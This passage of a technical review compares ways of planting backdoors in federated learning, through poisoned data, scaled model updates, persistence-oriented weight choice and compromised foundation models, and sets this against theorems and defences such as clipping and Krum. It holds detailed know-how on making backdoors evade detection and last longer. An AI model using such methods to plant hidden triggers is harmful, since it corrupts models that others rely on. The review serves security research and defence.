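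An attacker that expects inspection can settle for less than full replacement and keep its update within the range of honest ones, either by limiting the scaling or by training with a penalty for looking unusual. Less of the backdoor then reaches the global model in each round, so the attacker needs more rounds or more clients. If four of the ten clients in the example were malicious and each sent an update of size 1, the shift would be 0.4 without any scaling. Li, Wan and colleagues found in *DarkFed* (2024) that, against a server that clipped updates, model replacement nearly always succeeded when 20% of clients were malicious and almost never when 1% were.

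Evading detection can also conflict with keeping the backdoor in place. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the attacker a low learning rate so that it would find a backdoored model close to the current global one. Most models very close to that backdoored model lack the backdoor, however, so the next few honest updates moved the global model away from it, and the backdoor's success rate in the image experiments dropped. The rate then rose again without further attacks, apparently because the first attack had moved the global model to a region from which ordinary training led back to the backdoor. A higher learning rate would have avoided the drop but produced a more unusual update. The recovery also shows a limit of the ten-client example, in which a backdoor can only fade once the attacker has gone.

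Zhang and colleagues explain why backdoors fade by considering an attacker's model that differs from the global model in a single weight. After the attacker leaves, any honest update that involves this weight may reverse the attacker's change, so the backdoor's chance of surviving falls with every round. If the chance of erasure were 5% a round, the backdoor would have about even odds of lasting 14 rounds.

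This suggests putting the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change. Such weights exist because most of the size of a typical honest update comes from a small share of the weights. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues reported that their version of this idea could make existing backdoors last twice as long. When Lian and colleagues adapted it in 2026, it performed worse than a plain single attacker, though they caution that their adaptation may be weaker than the tuned original. Xie and colleagues see a general trend among recent attackers towards making subtle changes to the least significant weights, partly to get past defences.

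### What the data do and what the update does

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that most existing backdoor attacks combine poisoned data with an altered update, which makes the attack more effective. The derivation treats $X$ as given, so the same multiplication could deliver a model that labels striped cars as birds or one that labels them as frogs, depending on the poisoned data. The altered update determines how much of the backdoor reaches the global model and how long it stays there. Most well-known backdoor attacks are composite mainly because poisoned data are a convenient way to specify a backdoor, but averaging weakens their effect on the global model.

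The choice of data and its delivery are not fully separate, because the attacker's wording alone can change how large, and so how conspicuous, the update must be. For the earlier example, "pasta from Astoria is delicious", Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the required update size as 53.3. Replacing "is" with "tastes" lowered it to 26.7, and replacing "delicious" with "palatable" raised it to 89.5. They had expected such differences, since Bayes' rule suggests that an unpopular trigger sentence or a popular target word makes the attack easier.

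In the same word predictor, a backdoor with a rare trigger phrase can also persist even if the attacker does nothing special to its update, because the backdoor sits largely in weights that few honest clients change. Word embeddings made up 94% of the weights, and a client changes a word's embedding only if that word occurs in its own data. Zhang and colleagues say that their own method exploits under-represented weights, whereas the edge-case attack exploits under-represented data.

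### Whether an attacker needs poisoned data

The derivation does not depend on how the attacker obtained $X$, so in principle a client could plant a backdoor without ever training on a triggered example. The attacks that come closest to this differ widely in how much they rely on poisoned data.

CollaPois also relies on poisoned data, although Lian and colleagues class it as an attack through updates alone. In this attack, described by Lai and colleagues, the attackers pool the data of the clients they control, add a trigger to some of it and change the labels. They train one backdoored model on the mixture, outside the federated system, and share it. After that, the malicious clients don't have to train. Whenever the server selects one, that client returns some fraction of the difference between the shared model and the current global model. This is essentially the repeated attack from the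 example of the ten clients, with somewhat smaller steps.

CollaPois also benefits from the cancellation that model replacement relies on, because the malicious updates all point towards the same model, while honest updates scatter when clients have very different data. Lai and colleagues conclude that the more the honest clients' data differ, the fewer compromised clients the attackers need, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding about scaling. With 0.5% of clients compromised, the success rate exceeded 70% for 15% of the honest clients, which is serious for those clients but does not describe the system as a whole.

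Li and colleagues describe DarkFed as "data-free", but its attacker still trains on triggered examples. The attacker runs fake clients that have no data for the task, so it trains them on a substitute dataset, teaching the model to give the target answer when the trigger is present and to leave its other answers unchanged. In a preliminary test on a single model, outside federated training, the researchers used photographs of traffic signs to plant a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier, and it worked 99.8% of the time. Images made of random noise gave success rates between 80% and 98%, depending on the kind of noise. Clean accuracy barely changed in any of these cases. A backdoor links a trigger to an answer, and the rest of the picture apparently matters little.

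To find a backdoor made without poisoned training, one has to look outside federated learning. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) considers a company that gets its model from a supplier who edits the finished weights by hand. The supplier finds internal units that contribute little to ordinary answers and strengthens a path from the trigger through those units to the target class. Across four datasets, the backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by about 3%. The supplier needs around a hundred samples, with and without the trigger, to measure how the units respond, but never trains on them.

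The experiments of Hong and colleagues support their conclusion that the aim of planting a backdoor is separate from the method of poisoning. It is less clear whether hand editing would be practical for a federated client. The client could scale up an edited model like any other, but the model changes every round, and the edits would have to survive training by many honest clients. Hong and colleagues designed their edits to withstand further training by a single owner, which is encouraging for an attacker but is a different test. As a defence, they propose a cryptographic proof that the supplier carried out the agreed training. A similar proof from each client should rule out hand-edited weights but, like remote attestation, would not rule out mislabelled photographs.

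A backdoor can also enter before any client starts training. *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack in which the server generates synthetic training data with the help of a large language model that an attacker has compromised. The server trains its initial model on these poisoned data and sends it to the clients, who continue training on their own clean data. No client holds poisoned data or tampers with an update, so the attack uses neither of the two routes. The paper claims that the attack evades existing federated defences because there are no abnormal updates to find. This is a good argument that filters and robust aggregation would fail, but a weaker one that repair would, because repair works on the finished model regardless of who planted the backdoor.

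*Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (2024) extends the attack to a system in which the server repeatedly combines the clients' models and uses them to train its own. The backdoor persists without the attacker's further participation because every client starts with it. Averaging doesn't protect against this, since ten models that each have a shift of 1 still average to 1. Only the clients' training on clean data can reduce the shift.

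## What theorems say about the gap between the two routes

The update route gives an attacker at least as much power as the data route, because a client that controls its own messages can send any update that poisoned data would have produced. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats data poisoning as a special case of Byzantine failure. It is harder to determine whether the update route gives an attacker strictly more power.

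Within a single round, an attacker who can only poison data clearly has fewer possible updates than one who writes the update directly. Logistic regression, a simple two-class model, gives an input $x$ the probability $p$ of belonging to class 1. If the label is $y$ (0 or 1), the gradient of the loss on that example is $(p - y)\,x$. An attacker who can change only the label can produce just two gradients, $p\,x$ and $(p-1)\,x$. With ten examples, it has at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, whereas a client that writes its own update can send any vector. Changing the inputs as well gives the attacker more choice, but not complete freedom. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) points out that a CIFAR-10 picture consists of only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the weights in a typical deep network.

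But training lasts many rounds, and an attacker may care only about the final model. Poisoned data might lead to the same model by a different path.

### When poisoned data can reach the same model

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that this is so under certain conditions. They consider personalised federated learning, in which each client $i$ keeps its own local model $\theta_i$ and the server keeps a global model $w$ that connects them. Training minimises

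$$\sum_i L_i(\theta_i, D_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \lVert w - \theta_i \rVert^2$$

Here $L_i(\theta_i, D_i)$ is the loss of client $i$'s model on its dataset $D_i$. The second sum penalizes local models that are far from the global one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In each round, the server sends out $w$, and each client adjusts its local model and returns the gradient of its own penalty with respect to $w$.

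They define three attacks:

- In data poisoning, the attacker makes up a dataset and then follows the protocol.
- In a model attack, the attacker chooses a local model and uses it in every round, as if training had produced it.
- In a gradient attack, the attacker sends any gradient it likes in each round, provided that some local model could have produced it. The attack converges if these gradients settle down to a fixed value.

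Suppose the attacker wants the global model to become some target $w^\dagger$. By their Theorem 1, a converging gradient attack can bring the global model to $w^\dagger$ if and only if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the attacker has some dataset $D_s$ for which

$$\lVert w^*(D_s, D_{-s}) - w^\dagger \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where $D_{-s}$ stands for everyone else's data and $w^*$ for the global model that training produces. In other words, the two kinds of attack can reach the same targets.

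The theorem has three main conditions. The losses must be convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum). The learning rate must be constant. A client that supplies enough examples labelled by its preferred model must also get approximately that model back, with high probability, whatever data the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this last property local PAC* learning and proved that linear and logistic regression have it. In their examples, each client's loss is a sum over its data points, so a client with enough data can outweigh the penalty.

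The proof first converts a successful gradient attack, whose gradients settle at $g$, into an attack with a fixed local model. With the penalty above, the local model $\theta = w^\dagger - g/(2\lambda)$ produces exactly that gradient at the target $w^\dagger$, so an attacker who holds its local model at $\theta$ makes the global model converge to $w^\dagger$. The attacker then replaces this local model with data by labelling many inputs as $\theta$ would. Honest training on those examples recovers a model close to $\theta$, so the global model ends up close to $w^\dagger$. The converse is easier because any dataset leads to a local model and any local model leads to gradients.

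Suppose nine honest clients have so much data that their single-weight models stay at 0, and an attacker wants the global weight to be 1. The penalty is smallest when the global weight is the average of the ten local ones, so the attacker's local weight has to be 10. A gradient attacker would eventually send $2\lambda(1-10) = -18\lambda$. A data attacker doing linear regression would label each input $x$ as $10x$, which offsets the averaging by scaling the labels by ten instead of scaling the update, as model replacement does.

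The attacker may need conspicuous data to do this. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that, in linear regression, a single example can reach any target, but the size of its input grows in proportion to the number of clients $N$, and its label in proportion to $N^2$. Anyone who could inspect the data would probably notice such an example. The attacker could instead use about $N^2$ examples with inputs of ordinary size.

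In their experiment, ten honest clients each held 6,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The attacker wanted a model that read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with 9 read as 0. With 2,000 fabricated examples against the honest clients' 60,000, the attacker got the global model to adopt this labelling. However, many of the fabricated images had pixel values outside the normal range, and a version limited to valid pixel values needed significantly more data. The squared penalty also made the attack easier. When the researchers used the plain distance $\lVert w - \theta_i \rVert$ instead, which limits the size of any plausible gradient to $\lambda$, the corresponding gradient attack failed.

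The theorem also implies that limits on how well a server can defend against gradient attacks carry over to data poisoning. If $F$ of $N$ clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the global model and the average of the honest clients' preferred models is less than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest distance between any two of those preferred models. With one malicious client among ten, this factor is 1/9.

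The equivalence theorem lets the attacker use as many examples as it needs, so it does not show that the two routes are equivalent when the attacker's data is limited. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) gives a threshold for the share of poisoned data needed to reach a given model in ordinary, centralised training. The threshold can be calculated without training any model.

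The theorem also applies only to where training ends up. An attacker who replaces the model in one round and then leaves has no lasting effect in this setting, because honest training with convex losses eventually brings the global model back. In practice, a backdoor that works for a few hundred rounds might be enough for the attacker.

### Fitting the training data and coping with new data

A trained model can do badly because training failed to find the model that best fits the training data (optimisation error) or because it does worse on new data than on the training data (generalisation error). The comparison between the two routes depends on which error is considered.

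For optimisation error, Farhadkhani and colleagues found in 2024 that the routes are about equally harmful. Suppose $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious. Poisoned data alone can force an error of the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

where $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ and $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. They also proved that a server using a trimmed mean (which drops the most extreme values of each weight) together with momentum (which averages each client's gradients over time) can hold Byzantine clients to an error of the same order. By this measure, a server that prepares for arbitrary updates gives up nothing important compared with one that prepares only for poisoned data. The result covers smooth losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can vanish only at a global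 minimum. Some non-convex losses satisfy it.

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) finds a gap in generalisation, measured through uniform stability. Uniform stability is the most that the expected loss on any one input can change if someone changes a single example belonging to an honest client and trains again. An algorithm whose output depends heavily on single examples has learned the peculiarities of its training data, so its performance on that data is a poor guide to its performance on new data.

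Their server uses a robust rule called SMEA, which averages the $n-f$ gradients that agree best with one another. With convex losses, and $s$ examples per client, the instability under data poisoning is

$$\Theta\!\left(\eta\, C^2\, T \left[\frac{f}{n-f} + \frac{1}{(n-f)\,s}\right]\right)$$

and under Byzantine failures, when at least a third of the clients are malicious, it is at least

$$\Omega\!\left(\eta\, C^2\, T\, \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}\right)$$

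Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $T$ is the number of steps, and $C$ is the largest gradient any single example can produce. Ignoring constant factors, $\Theta$ means the worst case grows at exactly this rate, and $\Omega$ means it grows at least this fast.

With 15 clients, the terms that depend on the number of attackers are as follows.

| Malicious clients | Data poisoning, $f/(n-f)$ | Byzantine, $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ | Ratio |
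|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 3.0 |

The bounds omit constant factors, so the ratio's growth matters more than its exact value. The ratio grows without limit in larger systems as the malicious share approaches a half.

The construction behind the Byzantine bound shows where the extra power comes from. In a case with 15 clients, five are malicious, five honest clients send a gradient of 1, and the other five honest clients send −1, so the honest average is 0. If the attackers all send 2, the ten gradients closest together are the attackers' and the 1s, so SMEA discards the −1s and averages the rest to get 1.5. If one training example belonging to an honest client who sent 1 is changed, the attackers notice the difference because they can see every message, and they switch to a very large number. SMEA then discards their gradients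 and the average falls to about 0, so the model hardly moves in each step instead of moving by 1.5.

Poisoned clients cannot do this because they choose their data before training starts and cannot react when an honest client's example changes. Their gradients also come from real examples, so none can be larger than $C$, which is 1 here. They can still do some damage by setting up a near-tie. If three clients send −1, 0 and 0.99, SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99. A small change in the middle value can bring it closer to −1 than to 0.99, and the model then moves in the opposite direction.

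Boudou and colleagues simulated both attacks with 15 clients and between one and seven attackers. The Byzantine attack caused the larger generalisation error at every number of attackers. For fewer than five attackers, nobody has yet proved whether the gap keeps growing with the size of the system or is a constant factor. This case matters because someone might compromise a third of the clients when that means five hospitals out of 15, but could hardly compromise a third of a million phones.

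### Why the results are compatible

The equivalence theorem describes which models an attacker can reach when the server sums the gradients, while the stability bounds concern how much one honest example can affect the result, in the worst case, when the server uses a robust rule.

The poisoner also knows different things in the two settings. In the equivalence theorem, the attacker can choose a dataset that works against honest data that are already fixed. In Boudou and colleagues' analysis, the poisoner knows the distributions that honest data come from, but must commit to one dataset that stays the same when an honest example changes. Even if an attacker can reach a target for each possible set of honest data, it might need a different poisoned dataset each time, whereas a Byzantine client can adapt to the honest data during training.

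The 2024 result on optimisation is also compatible with the gap. Both kinds of attack can mislead the server about which direction reduces the loss, about equally in the worst case. In that analysis, honest clients draw fresh examples at each step, while Boudou and colleagues have them reuse a fixed training set, as a hospital or a phone usually would.

Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove, without revealing its dataset, that its update follows from data it committed to earlier. This would limit a Byzantine client to data poisoning. Their bounds suggest that this limit would help even though the poisoned data remain.

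### Wrong labels and the plain average

Data poisoners who can change only labels are weaker still, and against them a robust rule can be worse than no defence. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, compared the error that remains after long training. It is of the order of

$$\delta^2 A^2 \ \text{ for the plain average}, \qquad \rho^2 \xi^2 \ \text{ for a robust rule}$$

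where $\delta$ is the share of poisoned clients, $A$ is the furthest that a poisoned client's gradient can lie from the honest average, and $\xi$ is the furthest that an honest client's gradient can. The number $\rho$ describes how well the robust rule approximates the honest average, and while $\delta$ is below a third it cannot be smaller than $\delta/(1-2\delta)$.

The comparison depends on $A$ being finite. In softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes, a wrong label can change a gradient only by a limited amount because the input stays the same. An attacker who can scale its update faces no such limit, so the result for the plain average no longer applies.

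With a tenth of the clients poisoned, $\rho$ is at least $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$. The average has a smaller bound than the best possible robust rule if $0.1A < 0.125\,\xi$, that is, if the poisoned gradients stray less than 1.25 times as far as the honest ones. This can happen when honest clients are very different from one another. If they are alike, $\xi$ is small and the robust rule has a much smaller bound than the average.

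Peng and colleagues tested this with ten clients, one of which mislabelled its data. When each client held a single class of image, the plain average was the most accurate rule they compared, although every rule did worse than an average without an attack. When the clients had similar data, the plain average lost its advantage, and in softmax regression it was clearly the worst. Its advantage therefore depends on large differences between clients' data, as Peng and colleagues state. The result is still a good reason not to choose a robust rule merely because it withstands Byzantine clients, since it may treat honest clients with unusual data as attackers.

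### Turning gradient attacks into data

None of these theorems shows how to convert an attack on a deep network's updates into poisoned data, so researchers have tried to do it by search. Bouaziz and colleagues began with a malicious gradient and looked for images whose own gradients resembled it. The method comes from privacy attacks that reconstruct a client's data from its update. In those attacks a solution exists because real data produced the gradient, whereas a malicious gradient may have no matching image.

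The conversion sometimes worked. On CIFAR-10, with plain averaging and ordinary gradient descent, poisoned images making up 1% of each batch made training collapse in three out of four runs. The original gradient attacks were more reliable and, with plain averaging, reduced accuracy to about 10%, chance level, whether the server used ordinary gradient descent or Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. The poisoned images never made the model useless under Adam. Even at 20% of each batch, they lowered the best validation accuracy only from 67% to between 61% and 63%, though training took at least four times as long to reach that level.

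The attacker in these experiments knew the model's weights and made new images at every step. A malicious client might be able to do that, but someone who can only add photos to a phone's gallery before training could not. The experiments therefore show that poisoned data can reproduce much of a gradient attack, but not that ordinary data poisoning is as dangerous.

In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) restricted the attacker further, to flipping a limited number of labels in each round. In softmax regression, each label contributes separately to the gradient, so the attacker can score every possible flip by how far it turns the gradient away from the honest direction and choose the best ones. This choice is provably optimal for that round under plain averaging, though not necessarily over all of training. These flips did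 substantially more damage than random ones, and could reduce accuracy or destabilise training with only 5% of labels changed. Against the median and the trimmed mean, their effect approached that of a well-known gradient attack.

They also found that, for the same number of flips, an attacker does more damage with access to many examples than with access to a few. In 2024, Farhadkhani and colleagues seem to have found the opposite for clients with very different data, where poisoning a few clients completely is worse than poisoning a small part of every client's data. The difference probably comes from how the server combines updates. Under a plain average, it doesn't matter which client a bad label comes from, so a wider choice of labels can only help the attacker. Under a robust rule, a fully poisoned client can look like an honest one with unusual data.

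### Deep networks and backdoors

Most of these results don't cover a backdoor in a deep network, which is the case that matters most for composite attacks.

| Result | Does it cover deep networks? | Does it cover backdoors? |
|---|---|---|
| Data and gradient attacks reach the same models (Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) | Only the last layer, with the others fixed | In principle, as a choice of target model |
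| Similar optimisation error (Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) | Only if the loss meets the stated conditions | No |
| Larger generalisation error from Byzantine clients (Boudou and colleagues) | The main bounds are for convex losses, with further results for smooth non-convex ones | No |
| Plain average under label poisoning (Peng and colleagues) | Yes, if the loss is smooth and poisoned gradients stay bounded, as they did in tests on small networks | No |
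| Images made from malicious gradients (Bouaziz and colleagues) | Yes, by experiment | No |
| Optimal label flips (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi) | By experiment on small networks, but the proof is for softmax regression | No |

The equivalence theorem fails for whole deep networks because their weights are not unique. Swapping two internal units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs, so no dataset can distinguish the attacker's preferred version from the other. This may not matter much to an attacker, who cares about the model's outputs and not its weights. But proving that the outputs are equivalent would take a different argument, and deep networks also lack the convexity that the existing proof relies on.

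The theorem essentially applies to the last layer alone, with the other layers fixed, and the attacker's target could be a last layer that contains a backdoor. The attacker would then need inputs that the fixed layers map to particular vectors. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that an image generator could sometimes provide them. They ran a gradient attack on the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network, but they aimed to relabel whole classes rather than insert a backdoor.

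The bounds on error miss backdoors for a simpler reason. They measure the model's performance on honest clients' data, where a successful backdoor makes almost no difference. Suppose a defence guarantees a loss on honest data within 1% of the best possible. A model that labels every striped car as a bird could meet that guarantee if striped cars are rare enough. So even a proof that the two routes reduce accuracy on honest data equally would not show that they are equally good at planting backdoors.

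There is some evidence that an attacker with very limited control of the data can plant a backdoor. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe 2023 work by Jha and colleagues, who planted backdoors by changing only the labels of training examples, chosen so that training would follow a particular trajectory. This is a demonstration rather than a theorem, and it does not establish how well the attack would work when a server averages the poisoned client's update with those of many honest clients.

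## Experiments that compare data-only and composite attacks

The theorems do not show how much altering the update helps an attacker plant a backdoor in a deep network. Experimenters can measure this by planting the same backdoor twice, once through poisoned data alone and once with an altered update as well. Ideally nothing else would differ, but the attacker's training settings, data or knowledge of the defence often changed too, so some of the best-known results are harder to interpret than they look.

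### Model replacement and its baseline

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared model replacement with plain data poisoning on two tasks. For image classification, they divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and sampled ten per round. For word prediction, they treated 83,293 Reddit users as clients and sampled 100 per round.

When one attacker took part in a single round, model replacement immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without affecting clean accuracy, while poisoned data alone failed to plant the backdoor. Data poisoning also failed when the trigger was a pixel pattern. The model labelled 10% of triggered images as birds, the same share as a model with no backdoor would.

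Data poisoning did work when the attacker controlled many more clients and could take part repeatedly. The next table shows how many malicious clients each attack needed to reach about the same average success over 100 rounds. That average was 50% for words. For images, Bagdasaryan and colleagues say only that it was high. The last column follows from the sampling rates.

| Task | Attack | Malicious clients | Expected malicious updates |
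|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Model replacement | 1% | 10 of 1,000 |
| Images | Data alone | 20% | 200 of 1,000 |
| Words | Model replacement | 0.01% | 1 of 10,000 |
| Words | Data alone | 2.5% | 250 of 10,000 |

The paper is inconsistent about the last row. Its introduction gives 400 malicious clients out of 80,000, or 0.5%, which would mean about 50 malicious updates. Depending on which figure is correct, the data-only attacker needed 50 or 250 times as many clients as the composite one.

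These ratios would differ in other systems. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that data poisoning, unlike model replacement, gets much weaker as more clients take part in each round. The low server learning rate in the image experiments also reduced the weight of an ordinary update to 1%, compared with 10% under FedAvg with equal weights.

The data-only attacker may also have had unsuitable training settings. The attackers made more passes over the data than honest clients but used a lower learning rate, which suited model replacement. Summed over all passes, the attacker's learning rate in the image task was roughly half an honest client's. The paper's description suggests that the data-only attacker used the same settings. If so, its updates were probably smaller than those of a client that trained normally on poisoned data, and the comparison exaggerates the gap.

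In another test, on the word-prediction task, they varied the factor by which the attacker enlarged its update. The success rate rose with the factor and reached 100% at the value that fully offsets the averaging, though it was already high at smaller values. This is better evidence that enlarging the update helps a backdoor survive averaging, because the comparison does not depend on how a separate data-only attacker trained.

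### One mislabelled sandal

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) reported an even starker difference. They used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes, and divided it at random among ten clients, one of them malicious. All ten took part in every round. The attacker wanted the global model to classify one particular sandal as a sneaker. This is not quite a backdoor, because no trigger works on other pictures, so they measured the model's confidence in the wrong label instead of a success rate.

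The composite attacker trained on the mislabelled sandal and multiplied its update by ten. The global model's confidence that the sandal was a sneaker rose from 63% in round 2 to 93% in round 3 and 99% in round 4. The model continued to perform well on ordinary pictures.

The data-only attacker instead added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal picture to its share of about 6,000 pictures. The attack failed completely, whether the copies were identical or slightly noisy. Bhagoji and colleagues mention earlier work in which about 50 poisoned examples were enough to mislead a centrally trained network.

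They blame the averaging, but the choice of picture probably matters too. Each honest client had roughly 600 correctly labelled pictures of sandals, so their training could undo the attacker's change in every round, as in the ten-client example where honest clients also had photographs of striped cars.

The two attackers also trained on different data. The composite attacker computed its boosted update from the sandal alone, while the data-only attacker trained on copies of the sandal together with its ordinary pictures. When Bhagoji and colleagues enlarged the data-only attacker's update, the global model got worse, because this also amplified everything the client had learned from the ordinary pictures. So enlarging the update does not always turn a failed data poisoning attack into a successful composite one.

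The two research groups criticised each other's attacks. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote that model replacement is ineffective before the global model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that the boosted attack needs the attacker to participate in every round, changes the model's prediction for only one image, and fails to converge on large networks.

Bhagoji and colleagues also measured how avoiding detection affects the attack. They considered a server that tests each client's model on held-out images and compares the distances between updates. The update that was only enlarged never passed the accuracy test. A version also trained to resemble honest updates passed in almost every round, but it worked more slowly. The model's confidence in the wrong label was 17% in round 2 and 34% in round 3, but reached 88% in round 4.

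One of their results arguably counts as a data-only attack. When the server used a coordinate-wise median, the attacker trained only on the mislabelled sandal and did not enlarge its update, yet it succeeded with confidence close to 90% in 11 of 14 rounds. A client whose dataset contained only that sandal might have sent much the same update after ordinary training.

### Rare inputs

The evidence that data-only attacks can work became stronger when researchers chose inputs that honest clients seldom have. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan et al., 2020) introduced the edge-case attack and tested three versions, all trained on the same kind of mislabelled examples. The data-only attacker used the same training settings as honest clients. The second attacker kept its model within a set distance of the global model, and the third also enlarged its update.

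| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Clean accuracy before the attack | Mislabelled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | 10 | 77.7% | Southwest Airlines planes, as trucks |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | 88% | Sevens from Swedish church records, as ones |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 10 | 69.0% | People in traditional Cretan dress, under an unrelated label |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | 75% | Praise for the director Yorgos Lanthimos, as negative |
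| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 | 100 in the main text, 10 in the appendix | 18.9% | Sentences about Athens with unflattering endings |

They tested defences on the CIFAR-10, digit and tweet tasks, with one attacker participating every tenth round. In the tasks with ten clients per round, one update in 100 was therefore malicious. They plotted success rates over time but did not tabulate them, so it is clearer which attacks worked than how much their success rates differed.

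On CIFAR-10, the data-only attack gradually planted its backdoor despite norm clipping and despite RFA, an aggregation rule based on a geometric median. It failed against Krum and against Multi-Krum, which averages several selected updates. On tweets, it got past Multi-Krum but not Krum. Wang and colleagues found that training on the poisoned data usually moved the model farther than normal, which is what these two rules are designed to detect. Attackers who kept their model close to the global model got past all the defences in the comparison, and Krum even helped them.

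The two attackers also differed in their knowledge of the defence. Wang and colleagues tuned the composite attack's limits to the defence and tightened them when an initial choice failed, while the data-only attacker had no comparable chance to adapt. Wang and colleagues suggest that a data-only attacker might do better by preparing its dataset differently, for instance with altered copies of its examples. The results therefore show that an attacker who can adjust its training to the defence beats one who cannot, but they don't show how a data-only attacker would do if it could adapt its data to a known defence.

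Wang and colleagues attribute the success of their data-only attack, a type that had mostly failed in 2018, to its mixture of rare and ordinary examples, since too few rare ones made the attack weak. But their server also differed. It replaced the global model with the clients' average, so an average client among ten had a weight of about 10%, ten times as much as in the 2018 image experiments. On the digit task, the attacker also held 166 images, compared with an average of about 101 for honest clients, which would have given it extra weight under the version of FedAvg that Wang and colleagues describe.

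Their other tests suggest that the attack depends on how often the attacker takes part and how rare the attacked examples are among honest clients. When the attacker took part less often, the backdoor took longer to appear but still appeared if training ran long enough. When honest clients held half of the rare examples with correct labels, the attack was weaker but still fairly strong, and it weakened further when they held 90%.

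Because the attacker's data is rare, a defence that rejects the data-only attacker can also reject honest clients with rare data. In one test, Wang and colleagues gave an honest client 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from WOW, another airline. Krum kept out the backdoor, but it rejected this client as well, and the model did badly on WOW planes.

### How long the backdoor lasts

Zhang and colleagues compared better-matched attackers when they tested Neurotoxin in 2022. An ordinary poisoned client and a Neurotoxin client trained on the same kind of poisoned data, took part in the same number of rounds and faced the same norm clipping. The difference was that the Neurotoxin client avoided changing the weights that had changed most in the previous round. To identify those weights, it needed that round's combined update, which it could calculate from two successive global models, so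 it used slightly more information than the ordinary client.

The main task was word prediction on Reddit with 8,000 clients. Ten clients took part in each round, and one of them was malicious during the attack. Each attack lasted at least 40 rounds, because the ordinary client needed that many to reach 100% success with every trigger. The client's success despite the clipping is good evidence that the data route works.

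Zhang and colleagues then measured the backdoor's lifespan, their term for the number of rounds after the attack before the success rate fell below 50%. The triggers were common phrases about people, and the backdoored model completed them with insults.

| Trigger and setting | Rounds of attack | Lifespan, ordinary client | Lifespan, Neurotoxin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words | 40 | 17 | 70 | 4.1 |
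| Three words, with added noise | 40 | 13 | 41 | 3.2 |
| Three words | 80 | 78 | 123 | 1.6 |
| Two words | 80 | 54 | 93 | 1.7 |
| One word | 80 | 32 | 122 | 3.8 |
| Three words, 100 clients per round | 150 | 56 | 154 | 2.8 |

Both attackers had the same small effect on clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that Neurotoxin made backdoors last two to five times as long in most cases across ten language and image tasks.

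Neurotoxin's advantage was largest for triggers that faded quickly without it. Honest users type a single common word far more often than a particular three-word phrase, so their training probably erases the shorter trigger sooner. A trigger that included rare phrases such as "Roads in Athens" lasted longer without Neurotoxin, and Neurotoxin made it last longer still.

More rounds of attack also help the backdoor last longer. With the three-word trigger, the ordinary client's backdoor lasted 78 rounds after an 80-round attack, slightly longer than Neurotoxin's 70 rounds after a 40-round attack. This comparison is rough because the two experiments may have started at different stages of training, but it suggests that doubling the number of poisoned updates can prolong a backdoor about as much as using Neurotoxin.

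The noise that the server added as a defence shortened the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor by a larger proportion than that of the ordinary client's backdoor. Zhang and colleagues explain that noise disturbs all weights equally, including the ones Neurotoxin relies on, which honest updates barely change. Honest updates were already disturbing the weights that the ordinary client used.

The finding did not hold for the adapted version that Lian and colleagues tested in 2026. The 2022 experiments are good evidence that the choice of weights can make a backdoor last longer, but not that it generally does so by a fixed factor.

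### Triggers that the attacker optimises

In most of these experiments, the attacker chose a trigger and then tried to make the model learn it. In a more recent approach, the attacker searches for a trigger that the current model will learn easily. The attacker still implants the backdoor by training on poisoned examples, so in principle the attack can be data-only.

A3FL (2023), which Dao and colleagues class as data-based, is one of the best-known examples. In each round, one malicious client optimises a small patch of pixels on its own data and shares it with the other attackers. The aim is to find a patch that would keep working even if the global model were trained to unlearn it. According to *FedBAP* (2025), which proposes a defence, A3FL remains effective with a small attack budget and achieves high success rates against many recent defences.

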